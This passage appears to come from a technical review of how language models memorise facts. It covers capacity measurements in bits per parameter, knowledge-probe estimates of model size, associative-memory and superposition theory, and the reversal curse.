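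Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The 14 billion figure follows from their experiments if the ratio of 2 bits per parameter holds at that size. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is much less certain, because they estimate that the text has 20.5 billion words and assume, without measuring, that it contains fewer than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

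### Random sequences

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens instead of sentences about people. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence contains 704. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences using the trained model's predictions, and measured memorisation by how many fewer bits this took than encoding them without the model.

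As Morris and colleagues trained a model on more sequences, the number of bits it memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Averaged over models of different widths and depths, the limit was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the bits used to store each parameter raised capacity by less than a tenth. They summarise the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their abstract gives a range of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters for the whole study, but the 3.6 figure comes from models with about 100,000 to 20 million.

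Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits measure different things. The first figure counts every token in a random sequence as information, while the second counts only the name and attributes in a biography, although the model also has to learn the sentences around them and connect each attribute to the right name. Training also differed. Morris and colleagues' models processed about two billion sequences, so a model with 36,000 sequences to learn was trained on each one more than 50,000 times. For facts that a model is supposed to state on request, 2 bits is the more relevant figure. Both figures are the best results of particular training procedures, and a better procedure could raise them.

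Real text can also be compressed by learning its patterns. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web pages, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more text, the models retained less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen.

### How capacity grows with size

If every parameter holds about 2 bits, a model with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many facts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found this linear relationship using real data, a table of 10 million companies with fields such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of (company, field, value) triples of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters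 correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

Triples from Wikidata, a public database, also gave a straight line. Lu and colleagues extended it to all 15 billion Wikidata triples and estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise them in 100 passes through the data. That is 67 parameters per triple, which could hold 134 bits at 2 bits each, far more than most triples contain. Short training probably explains part of the excess, since capacity in their tests kept rising until about 1,000 passes. The estimate also extrapolates to a model thousands of times larger than any they trained.

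Their models saved little space on facts that a person would consider redundant. Learning to name a company's legal representative, and to name the company given the representative, took as much capacity as learning the same number of unrelated facts. Differences that could be worked out from stored facts, such as the gap between two companies' longitudes, took no less capacity. The models saved space only when two fields of the same company were closely related, like its type and the code for that type. The one-sided marriages in GPTKB are less surprising if a reverse link takes as much capacity as a new fact.

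Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that such studies underestimate capacity because they train models too briefly and tune the training settings too little. They generated random triples with three relations and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them without error. For each dataset, they tried many combinations of settings and trained models on each fact up to 40,000 times.

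The necessary width *d* grew remarkably slowly with the number of facts *N*:

*d* ≈ 2.756 · ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

When the number of facts *N* rose 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, the required width *d* rose only from about 10 to 19. Statistical tests rejected both a linear and a power-law relationship between the two. The number of weights in the attention and feed-forward parts depends on *d*², so it grows as (log *N*)², much more slowly than the number of facts. This suggests that a slightly wider model could hold far more facts.

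But the model for 49,920 facts has only 4,617 weights in its attention and feed-forward parts, and the facts contain about 700,000 bits. That would be 152 bits per weight, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. Most of the information must be somewhere else, and the only other place is the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table had a row for each of 16,640 entities and grew in step with the number of facts. By their own count, it made up 99% of the largest model:

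| Facts | Width needed | Share of weights outside the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The last column levels off slightly above 2 bits, almost exactly at the limit Allen-Zhu and Li found. In a further test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, which shrank the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45 because the rest of the network had to make up for the smaller embedding table. Counting all weights, the model with the large table stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the one with the small table about 1.8, both close to the same limit.

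At a width of 8, models with one layer and sixteen layers stored similar amounts per parameter, about 2.0 and 1.9 bits over all the weights. Depth seemed to add less capacity than this because the sixteen-layer model could learn 4,850 facts, less than seven times the one-layer model's 730. But here too the smaller dataset needed a much smaller table.

The logarithmic law describes how wide a network must be when its embedding table can grow, and it is compatible with a total capacity proportional to size. The law can't hold indefinitely for an ordinary language model, because the table stays the same size however many facts the training text contains. In GPT-3 the table makes up less than 1% of the weights. An entity whose name spans several tokens, such as "Space Needle", has no row of its own in the table, so additional facts about such entities must mostly go into the other weights, which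 can hold only a limited number of bits each.

Tuning still matters, because when Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the number of weights needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Only with the full search did models need less width for symmetric relations, in which "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A". Lu and colleagues' models might therefore have saved more space with better training, although their reverse questions were harder because answering them meant naming a company instead of applying the same relation again.

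A mathematical result seems to allow much greater capacity. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise one label for each of *N* input sequences with a number of parameters that grows roughly as √*N*, and that no transformer can do it with fewer, apart from logarithmic factors. A million labels would take on the order of 1,000 parameters rather than hundreds of thousands.

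The proof assumes that different tokens have clearly separated vectors, and it allows each parameter to be a very precise number. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so storing them in 1,000 parameters takes about 1,000 bits, or hundreds of digits, per parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato count this precision separately and note that a model's size in bits is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits in each. With 16-bit parameters, the √*N* construction does not work for large *N*, and the number of parameters must again grow in proportion to the information.

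Basareh and colleagues' results do not break the bound either. For 49,920 facts, √*N* is 223, far below even the 4,617 weights outside the table. If their formula held for much larger datasets, the number of weights outside the table would fall below √*N* at roughly 700 million facts, but the bound applies to all trained weights, including those in the table.

### Judging size by obscure facts

Experiments with invented facts use small models and ideal training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether knowledge also increases with size among models that companies have released. The study used 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a particular bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model cannot work out such answers from general principles, so it must have stored them.

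Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The last tier contained questions that all six missed. A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. An audit removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

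Among 93 open models with known sizes, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). This is compatible with capacity growing in proportion to size, because each tier covers a much larger pool of facts than the one before. A model with ten times the capacity can learn ten times as many facts and still advance by only about one tier.

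The relation can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's size from its score. Li tested this by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters has an interval from about 100 billion to 1 trillion. The method compares models with one another and does not depend on the estimate of 2 bits per parameter.

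For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that inactive experts also held facts in small models.

Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no higher on obscure facts than older ones of the same size, to within statistical error. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 1.3 points a month if small models had caught up with larger predecessors as rapidly as they have on many reasoning tests. A limit on storage would explain the lack of a clear improvement, but so might changes in training data, for instance if developers replaced some general web text with mathematics and code.

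Training data can also make two models of the same size score very differently. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with 18 billion, while Nvidia's Nemotron 70B scored like one with 490 billion. How often the training text states a particular fact probably matters a great deal. On a subset of 78 questions, Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, though, while very few give the year it opened.

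Refusals lower the score without showing that knowledge is missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 51.1% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and scored 72.6%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so the estimates for cautious models are best read as lower bounds. The score also counts a fact as missing when the model has stored it but cannot recall it.

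The estimates for closed models are the weakest part of the study. An early version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they also distrusted. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version dropped the penalty for wrong answers and estimated 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so there is little data for calibrating estimates at that scale. The finding of no improvement over time, however, held up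 in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made.

### A worked estimate

These measurements make it possible to estimate how many parameters a network of facts requires. GPTKB 2.0, the crawl of GPT-5.1, contains about 15.8 million links from one entity to another, among 1.59 million entities. Given the subject and the relation, picking the object out of 1.59 million takes at most

log₂ 1,590,000 ≈ 20.6 bits.

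It usually takes fewer, because the object of "capital of" has to be a country or region, and some objects are much more common than others. At 20.6 bits each, 15.8 million links contain about 325 million bits. How many parameters this requires depends on the conditions of training:

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the links |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, very long training | 3.6 | 90 million |
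| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 163 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 325 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths useless text | 0.05 | 6.5 billion |

At 2 bits per parameter, the links would fit into less than a thousandth of GPT-3's weights. But the calculation leaves out much of what even this knowledge base contains. It treats each link as pointing to an entity by number, whereas a language model has to spell out the entity's name. If a name takes 50 bits, 1.59 million names require another 40 million parameters. The model also has to store which relations apply to which subject.

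More than half of GPTKB 2.0's 38.4 million triples do not link two entities. Many end in a literal value, such as a date, a number or a descriptive phrase. An exact date within a span of 500 years contains about 17.5 bits, nearly as much as a link, and a phrase can contain far more. GPTKB 2.0 also contains only a sample of what GPT-5.1 can state, and reverse or derived facts may require separate storage.

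Limited exposure probably makes a larger difference. Ordinary training text may mention an obscure person only a handful of times, and Lu and colleagues' models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately in fewer than 35 passes. Most of the surrounding text is other material that competes for the same weights, as the useless biographies did. The links alone need 40 times as many parameters under the conditions in the last row of the table as they do under ideal conditions.

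GPTKB's links could fit into a network of 163 million parameters, but a real model that knows them needs far more, because the same weights also have to encode grammar, vocabulary in many languages, programming, writing styles and methods of reasoning. No experiment has measured how a large model divides its capacity between these and facts about the world.

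## How weights can store associations in theory

A matrix can store many pairs of terms in the same entries using only multiplication and addition, though each pair slightly disturbs the others. This method predates language models by decades. It shows how a grid of numbers can hold facts, whereas capacity experiments only measure how many facts a network holds.

### Many pairs in one matrix

Let a vector k, the key, stand for a landmark, and a vector v, the value, for its city. The product v kᵀ is a matrix in which the number in row *a* and column *b* is the *a*-th number of v times the *b*-th number of k. If k has length 1, multiplying this matrix by k returns v, because (v kᵀ) k = v (k · k) = v. To store several pairs, add up their matrices:

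W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

This is a linear associative memory. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, call it a Hebbian memory and cite work by Teuvo Kohonen from 1972 as an early source. Three facts are enough to try it out:

| Landmark | Key | City | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (½, ½, ½, ½) | Seattle | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Eiffel Tower | (½, ½, −½, −½) | Paris | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
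| Big Ben | (½, −½, ½, −½) | London | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

With these values, the first three rows of W are the three keys, and the fourth row contains only zeros. Looking up the Space Needle means taking the dot product of its key with each row. The first row gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 and the second gives ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. The other two also give 0, so the result is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is Seattle. The other landmarks work too because the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. Each city has its own row only because its vector has a single nonzero entry. Rotating all the city vectors together would spread every fact over all sixteen numbers in W, but each lookup would still give the right city.

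Now add the Colosseum, with the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 0, 1) for Rome. Its key has a dot product, or overlap, of ½ with each of the others, and the lookups now give these scores:

| Key | Seattle | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Big Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Colosseum | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The right city still has the highest score every time, but interference can add up. If the first three landmarks had been the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Notre-Dame, all in Paris, the Colosseum's key would have given Paris a score of ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 and Rome only 1. The memory would then have returned Paris as the Colosseum's city.

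### Why many dimensions help

A space with *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, but far more directions fit if they may overlap slightly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) defines two vectors as ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε. Random vectors meet this condition easily in high dimensions, because two random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. That is ½ in four dimensions, as in the example, but only 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions.

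Careful arrangement can't reduce this typical overlap by much. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a bound which implies that any set of 50,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions includes a pair that overlaps by at least 1/67. The number of directions that fit depends heavily on how much overlap is tolerable. In 4,096 dimensions, one could expect to draw roughly 100,000 random directions before any two overlapped by more than 0.1, and more than a billion billion before any two overlapped by more than 0.2.

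These small overlaps determine how many pairs a matrix can store. Suppose W holds *N* pairs whose keys and values point in random directions. In the score for a wrong answer, each stored pair contributes about 1/*d*, the product of a 1/√*d* overlap between keys and a 1/√*d* overlap between values. The contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so they add up to about √*N*/*d*.

For 100,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the typical wrong score is about 0.08, and the highest of 100,000 wrong scores would typically be about a third of the right answer's score of 1. For a million pairs, the typical wrong score is 0.24, and the highest would often exceed 1. The matrix can therefore store 100,000 random pairs, about 24 times its number of dimensions, but not a million.

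In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that the number of pairs a *d* × *d* matrix can store grows with *d*², its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. Orthogonal keys would limit it to *d* pairs. The proof assumes that no two keys share an answer. Without this assumption, the capacity can fall to about *d*, for the same reason that three landmarks in Paris outweighed Rome. Nichani and colleagues also show that a single step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces exactly the sum Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, so training could plausibly arrive at it.

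The plain sum is inefficient, however. Picking one of 100,000 answers takes about 17 bits, so storing 100,000 pairs in 16.8 million weights works out to 0.1 bits per weight, a twentieth of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained transformers.

### Superposition

Almost orthogonal directions also allow superposition, in which a model's activations represent more features than they have dimensions. However, when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction also appears slightly active.

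Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

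Rarity helps because features interfere only when they are active. If 100 features are active at once in 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps cause interference of about √100/64 = 0.16 in an inactive feature, and a nonlinearity that discards small values can remove most of it. If 4,096 features are active, the interference is about 1, as large as a real signal. Superposition suits a language model well because any one passage of text concerns only a tiny fraction of what it has learned about.

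Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Liu and colleagues later examined the output matrices, which contain one vector per token, of four families of open models. All four had far more token vectors than dimensions, and the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width, much as it would for evenly spread directions. This is good evidence that real models represent tokens in superposition, but it doesn't show that they store facts the same way. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds that the toy model switches from representing some features to representing all of them at a critical width, beyond which the error falls in inverse proportion to the width.

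### A feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The landmark example left out the relation. A model has to give different answers about the Space Needle's city and its height, so the key must combine a subject with a relation, for instance by adding their vectors s and r. But multiplying that sum by a single matrix W gives W(s + r) = Ws + Wr, so the matrix can't add anything for the combination beyond what it returns for the subject and the relation separately.

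The nonlinearity in a feed-forward layer removes this limit. The layer computes W_out · f(W_in · x). Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that such layers work as key-value memories. Suppose all the subject and relation vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and one row of W_in is the sum of the vectors for "Space Needle" and "located in". The dot product of this row with x is 2 if x contains both vectors and 1 if it contains only one. If f subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero, the hidden unit outputs 0.5 for a full match and 0 for a partial one. If the unit's column of W_out is twice the vector for Seattle, a full match adds exactly the Seattle vector to the residual stream.

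*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete layer of this kind, in which f squares its input, so a full match gives 4 and a partial match 1. The layer has three hidden units for each pair of a subject and an answer. One unit returns the answer, another returns the relation, and a third returns the subject when given the answer and the relation. Recalling the Space Needle from Seattle therefore takes a separate unit, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that reverse facts took as much capacity as new ones.

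Storing each fact in its own hidden unit is easy to understand but very wasteful. In a model of width 4,096, each hidden unit has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so a fact containing perhaps 20 bits would take up 8,192 parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 49,152 hidden units each, so its feed-forward layers could hold only about 4.7 million facts this way. At 2 bits per parameter, the same layers could hold more than ten billion links of the kind in GPTKB.

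Nichani and colleagues avoid the waste by having every hidden unit take part in storing every fact. They fill the first matrix with random numbers, so that each unit responds a little to many keys, and compute the second matrix as a sum over all the facts. With enough units, the layer's output is approximately

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · x)ᵖ

This layer works like the linear memory, except that it raises each overlap to a power *p*. The stored key that matches x exactly still has an overlap of 1, but an accidental overlap of 1/64 shrinks to 1/4,096 when squared and to 1/262,144 when cubed. The number of facts the layer can store grows with *m* · *d*, where *m* is the number of hidden units, again apart from logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues trained small memories of both kinds and found that capacity grew as the theorems predict.

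### Attention weights can store facts too

Nichani and colleagues then consider a one-layer transformer. The input contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. They prove that the model can do this perfectly if the number of weights in either the attention or the feed-forward part is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

If the feed-forward part stores the facts, attention only has to find the subject and the relation and pass on the sum of their vectors. If attention stores them, its matrices act as linear memories that turn "France" into the sum of all the answers about France, such as its capital and its president, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This works only if different relations have different possible answers, which Nichani and colleagues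 assume. If someone was born in London and died in Paris, the two cities would tie as the person's birthplace, because both are answers about the person and both are possible birthplaces.

Trained models showed the same flexibility. Nichani and colleagues trained transformers on 1,024 facts about 32 subjects. They could shrink the feed-forward part and enlarge attention, or the reverse, and still get nearly perfect accuracy, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. So the facts themselves don't determine which part of a transformer stores them. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones.

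A separate theorem shows that, in a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the model has learned which answers belong to a relation, but its answer does not yet depend on the subject. At that stage, a prompt for the capital of France would produce an arbitrary capital. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) also analyses training, but with overlapping vectors, and finds that for short inputs the trained model reaches the best possible capacity of about *m* · *d*.

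According to Nichani and colleagues, no method could do much better than these constructions, because the weights need at least as many bits as the facts contain. But this comparison ignores logarithmic factors, which can be large. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) show in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the proven upper limit on the feed-forward construction's size exceeds this minimum by a factor of log¹¹ *F* for *F* facts, which is in the trillions for a million facts. The construction does far better in experiments, but the proof alone can't explain how trained layers store facts so compactly.

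### Building more efficient layers

A layer that produces all *d* numbers of the answer's vector directly needs about *d* parameters per fact. Dugan and colleagues reduced this number by first turning each key into a short code and then using a single matrix to expand the code into a full vector. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, explains that for *F* facts, a code of about log *F* numbers is enough, because randomly compressing *F* vectors to that length still leaves them distinguishable. The layer then needs about *F* log *F* parameters, which matches the theoretical minimum as long as the answer vectors aren't too close together.

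For each number in the code, Dugan and colleagues solve a system of *F* linear equations, one per fact, with at least *F* unknown weights. Each weight in the solution generally depends on all the facts at once, so no fact can be located in a particular weight.

Garcia and colleagues reached the same efficiency with a design closer to the linear memory. Their hidden units multiply two random projections of the input, which has the effect of squaring the overlaps, and the output matrix is a sum over the facts. They focus on the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. In the table with the Colosseum, every margin is ½. For random keys and values, the smallest margin in their layer is at least

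1 − *C* √(*F* log *F* / (*m* *d*))

where *C* is a constant. The 1 comes from the matching fact and the rest is interference from all the others. The margin stays positive as long as *m* · *d*, and with it the number of parameters *P*, is large enough compared with *F* log *F*. Turned around, this gives the capacity:

*F* = Θ(*P* / log *P*)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, ignoring constant factors. The formula includes a logarithm because picking an answer from a longer list takes more information. Going from a million facts to a billion raises the information in each fact from about 20 bits to 30, so the layer needs about 1,500 times as many parameters instead of 1,000. The formula treats parameters as exact numbers. When Garcia and colleagues limit the parameters' precision, the total number of bits grows by another logarithmic factor.

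A transformer can store a fact and still fail to use it, because attention always mixes a little of the surrounding tokens into the key used to look it up. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing layers of different widths into a one-layer transformer. When queried directly, a layer gave only correct answers once its smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer kept making mistakes until the margin was well above zero. The more irrelevant tokens the input contained, the more the keys could be distorted.

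Dugan and colleagues had found a related trade-off. Spacing the answer vectors further apart let a layer store more facts, but the transformer could then retrieve a smaller share of them, apparently because such layers are too sensitive to small changes in their input. They also had to alter the transformer to make it use a ready-made layer. Among other changes, they removed the residual connections and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention could not store the facts. When they replaced the layer with one that held different facts, the transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time.

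Ordinary training still produces more compact layers than either group could design. Dugan and colleagues' layers needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones. The gap narrowed to about four times when they kept the two-part structure but let training set the weights, so most of it came from how the weights were chosen rather than from the structure. Garcia and colleagues' best design needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer when tested on its own, and at most three times as many inside a transformer.

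### What trained models might do instead

*MLPs are Hebbians* presents a theorem that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of a set of examples, after a correction for how its hidden units vary together. The values in this memory are the layer's own outputs for those examples. The equivalence is not evidence that training stored facts in this form, because it is an algebraic identity that also holds for a layer with random weights.

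Storing *F* facts takes at least about *F* log *F* parameters because of the amount of information they contain. The number of parameters grows at this rate for every efficient storage method, so a close match in efficiency doesn't show that two methods use the same mechanism.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different mechanism, in which the vectors that represent the subjects store the facts. A person's vector is the sum of vectors for their birthplace, occupation and so on, and a small feed-forward part only extracts the one that matches the relation in the query. The vectors need a width of about *R* log *N* for *N* subjects with *R* relations each. The total number of parameters is similar to that of other methods, but most of them are in the embedding table, which is also where most of the information in Basareh and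 colleagues' models must have been.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models that learned this solution on their own. When the researchers froze one model's feed-forward part and gave the subjects new vectors suited to an entirely new set of facts, it returned the new answers without further training. A layer that stored the old facts as keys and values could not have done so. In a language model, a name like "Space Needle" has no vector of its own in the embedding table, but Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might assemble one. Some weights in those layers would then have to store the facts, perhaps as a key-value memory, and later layers would only select from them.

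Nearly all of these results concern transformers with a single layer, and most also assume that each name is one token and that vectors stay fixed during training. A large language model has dozens of layers and learns its vectors during training. It could use attention, feed-forward weights and embeddings together, in proportions that vary by fact. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models use such memories, and whether researchers can determine which part of a model stores a particular fact.

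## Training experiments with invented facts

In theory, weights could store a fact in several ways, and training determines which of them a model uses. Web text is poor material for studying this. A model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a copy of the same question with its answer. Deleting that question from the training text would not rule out the second possibility, because a French version or a misspelt copy might remain. Researchers therefore invent people and facts, so that they know what a model has seen, how often and in what words. They can also choose each attribute independently so that no fact follows from another.

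### From memorised text to answers

Before their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to test whether a model that has memorised a text can also answer questions about it. They trained models on 100,000 six-sentence biographies, one per person. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of texts, using questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half. The models had already seen those people's biographies and learned the question format, so they only had to use the two together.

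| Biographies per person in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered few questions correctly. More than half of their correct answers were birth dates, the one attribute that always came directly after the name. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the text solved the problem.

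To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read a person's attributes from the last layer's activations at several points in the biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, until the word just before the employer's name. These models had evidently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university. In models that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text stated any of them.

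If we view the model as a key-value memory, the wording of the training text affects what the key is. If the sentences always come in the same order, the key can include the earlier sentences, which a question does not supply. If the order and wording vary, only the name is always present, so the model learns to use the name as the key. In a further test, the probes received only a name, and their accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the model's answers. These probes show at which token an attribute becomes readable, but not which layer's weights supplied it, because they read only the last layer.

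A model can learn to recall facts it has seen in only one wording if its training text paraphrases other, similar facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training text and fine-tuned the model on questions about only these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When they used Meta's Llama to write the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary encyclopaedia and book text instead of the celebrity biographies did not have this effect.

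A model trained on the web learns from text that describes many people in many ways, so it probably does not fail as badly on rare facts as the models trained on one biography per person did. The exact percentages depend on the artificial text. It is safer to conclude that varied wording matters, since this held for both the template biographies and the more natural ones.

### The reversal curse

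Training on varied wordings of a fact links a name to its attributes, but not the attributes back to the name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty of the facts always had the name first and thirty always had the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. The training text also presented other celebrities in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

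| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers prompted the model with a description that had appeared only after the name in training, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model, its size or the training settings did not help, nor did using a much larger dataset. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights rather than in the model's ability to make the inference.

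Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not published the training text and may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, probably because few texts mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer first and then identify Tom Cruise as her son.

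The linear associative memory shows why training in one direction leaves the other empty. Suppose that k is the vector for the Space Needle and v the vector for Seattle, both of length 1. Learning to predict "Seattle" after "Space Needle" adds the matrix v kᵀ. Looking up Seattle then gives

(v kᵀ) v = v (k · v) ≈ 0,

because two unrelated vectors barely overlap. Finding the Space Needle from Seattle takes a different matrix, k vᵀ. Next-token training on "The Space Needle is in Seattle" never adds it, because the model predicts "Space Needle" from the words before it, and "Seattle" comes later.

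*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. After training only in the forward direction, the model gives every candidate the same score on a reverse question. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 by tracking how a simplified model changes during training, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

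If the prediction task is the cause, changing it should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their original word order. They argue that even trillions of tokens do not remove the problem, because most things appear so rarely that a fact about them may be written in only one order.

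Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such remedies change inside a model. One of their methods places a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence. If the name is blanked out, the model has to predict it from a context that already contains the description. On the fictitious celebrities, this method raised accuracy on reverse questions to 45%, and a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides reached 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out the name, accuracy fell to zero for both.

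Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activations in the feed-forward layers as the models answered forward and reverse questions about the same fact. The two patterns were far apart. For the model trained with blanked-out copies, a linear probe could not tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models had stored two separate entries. The probe could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated relation between the entries may exist.

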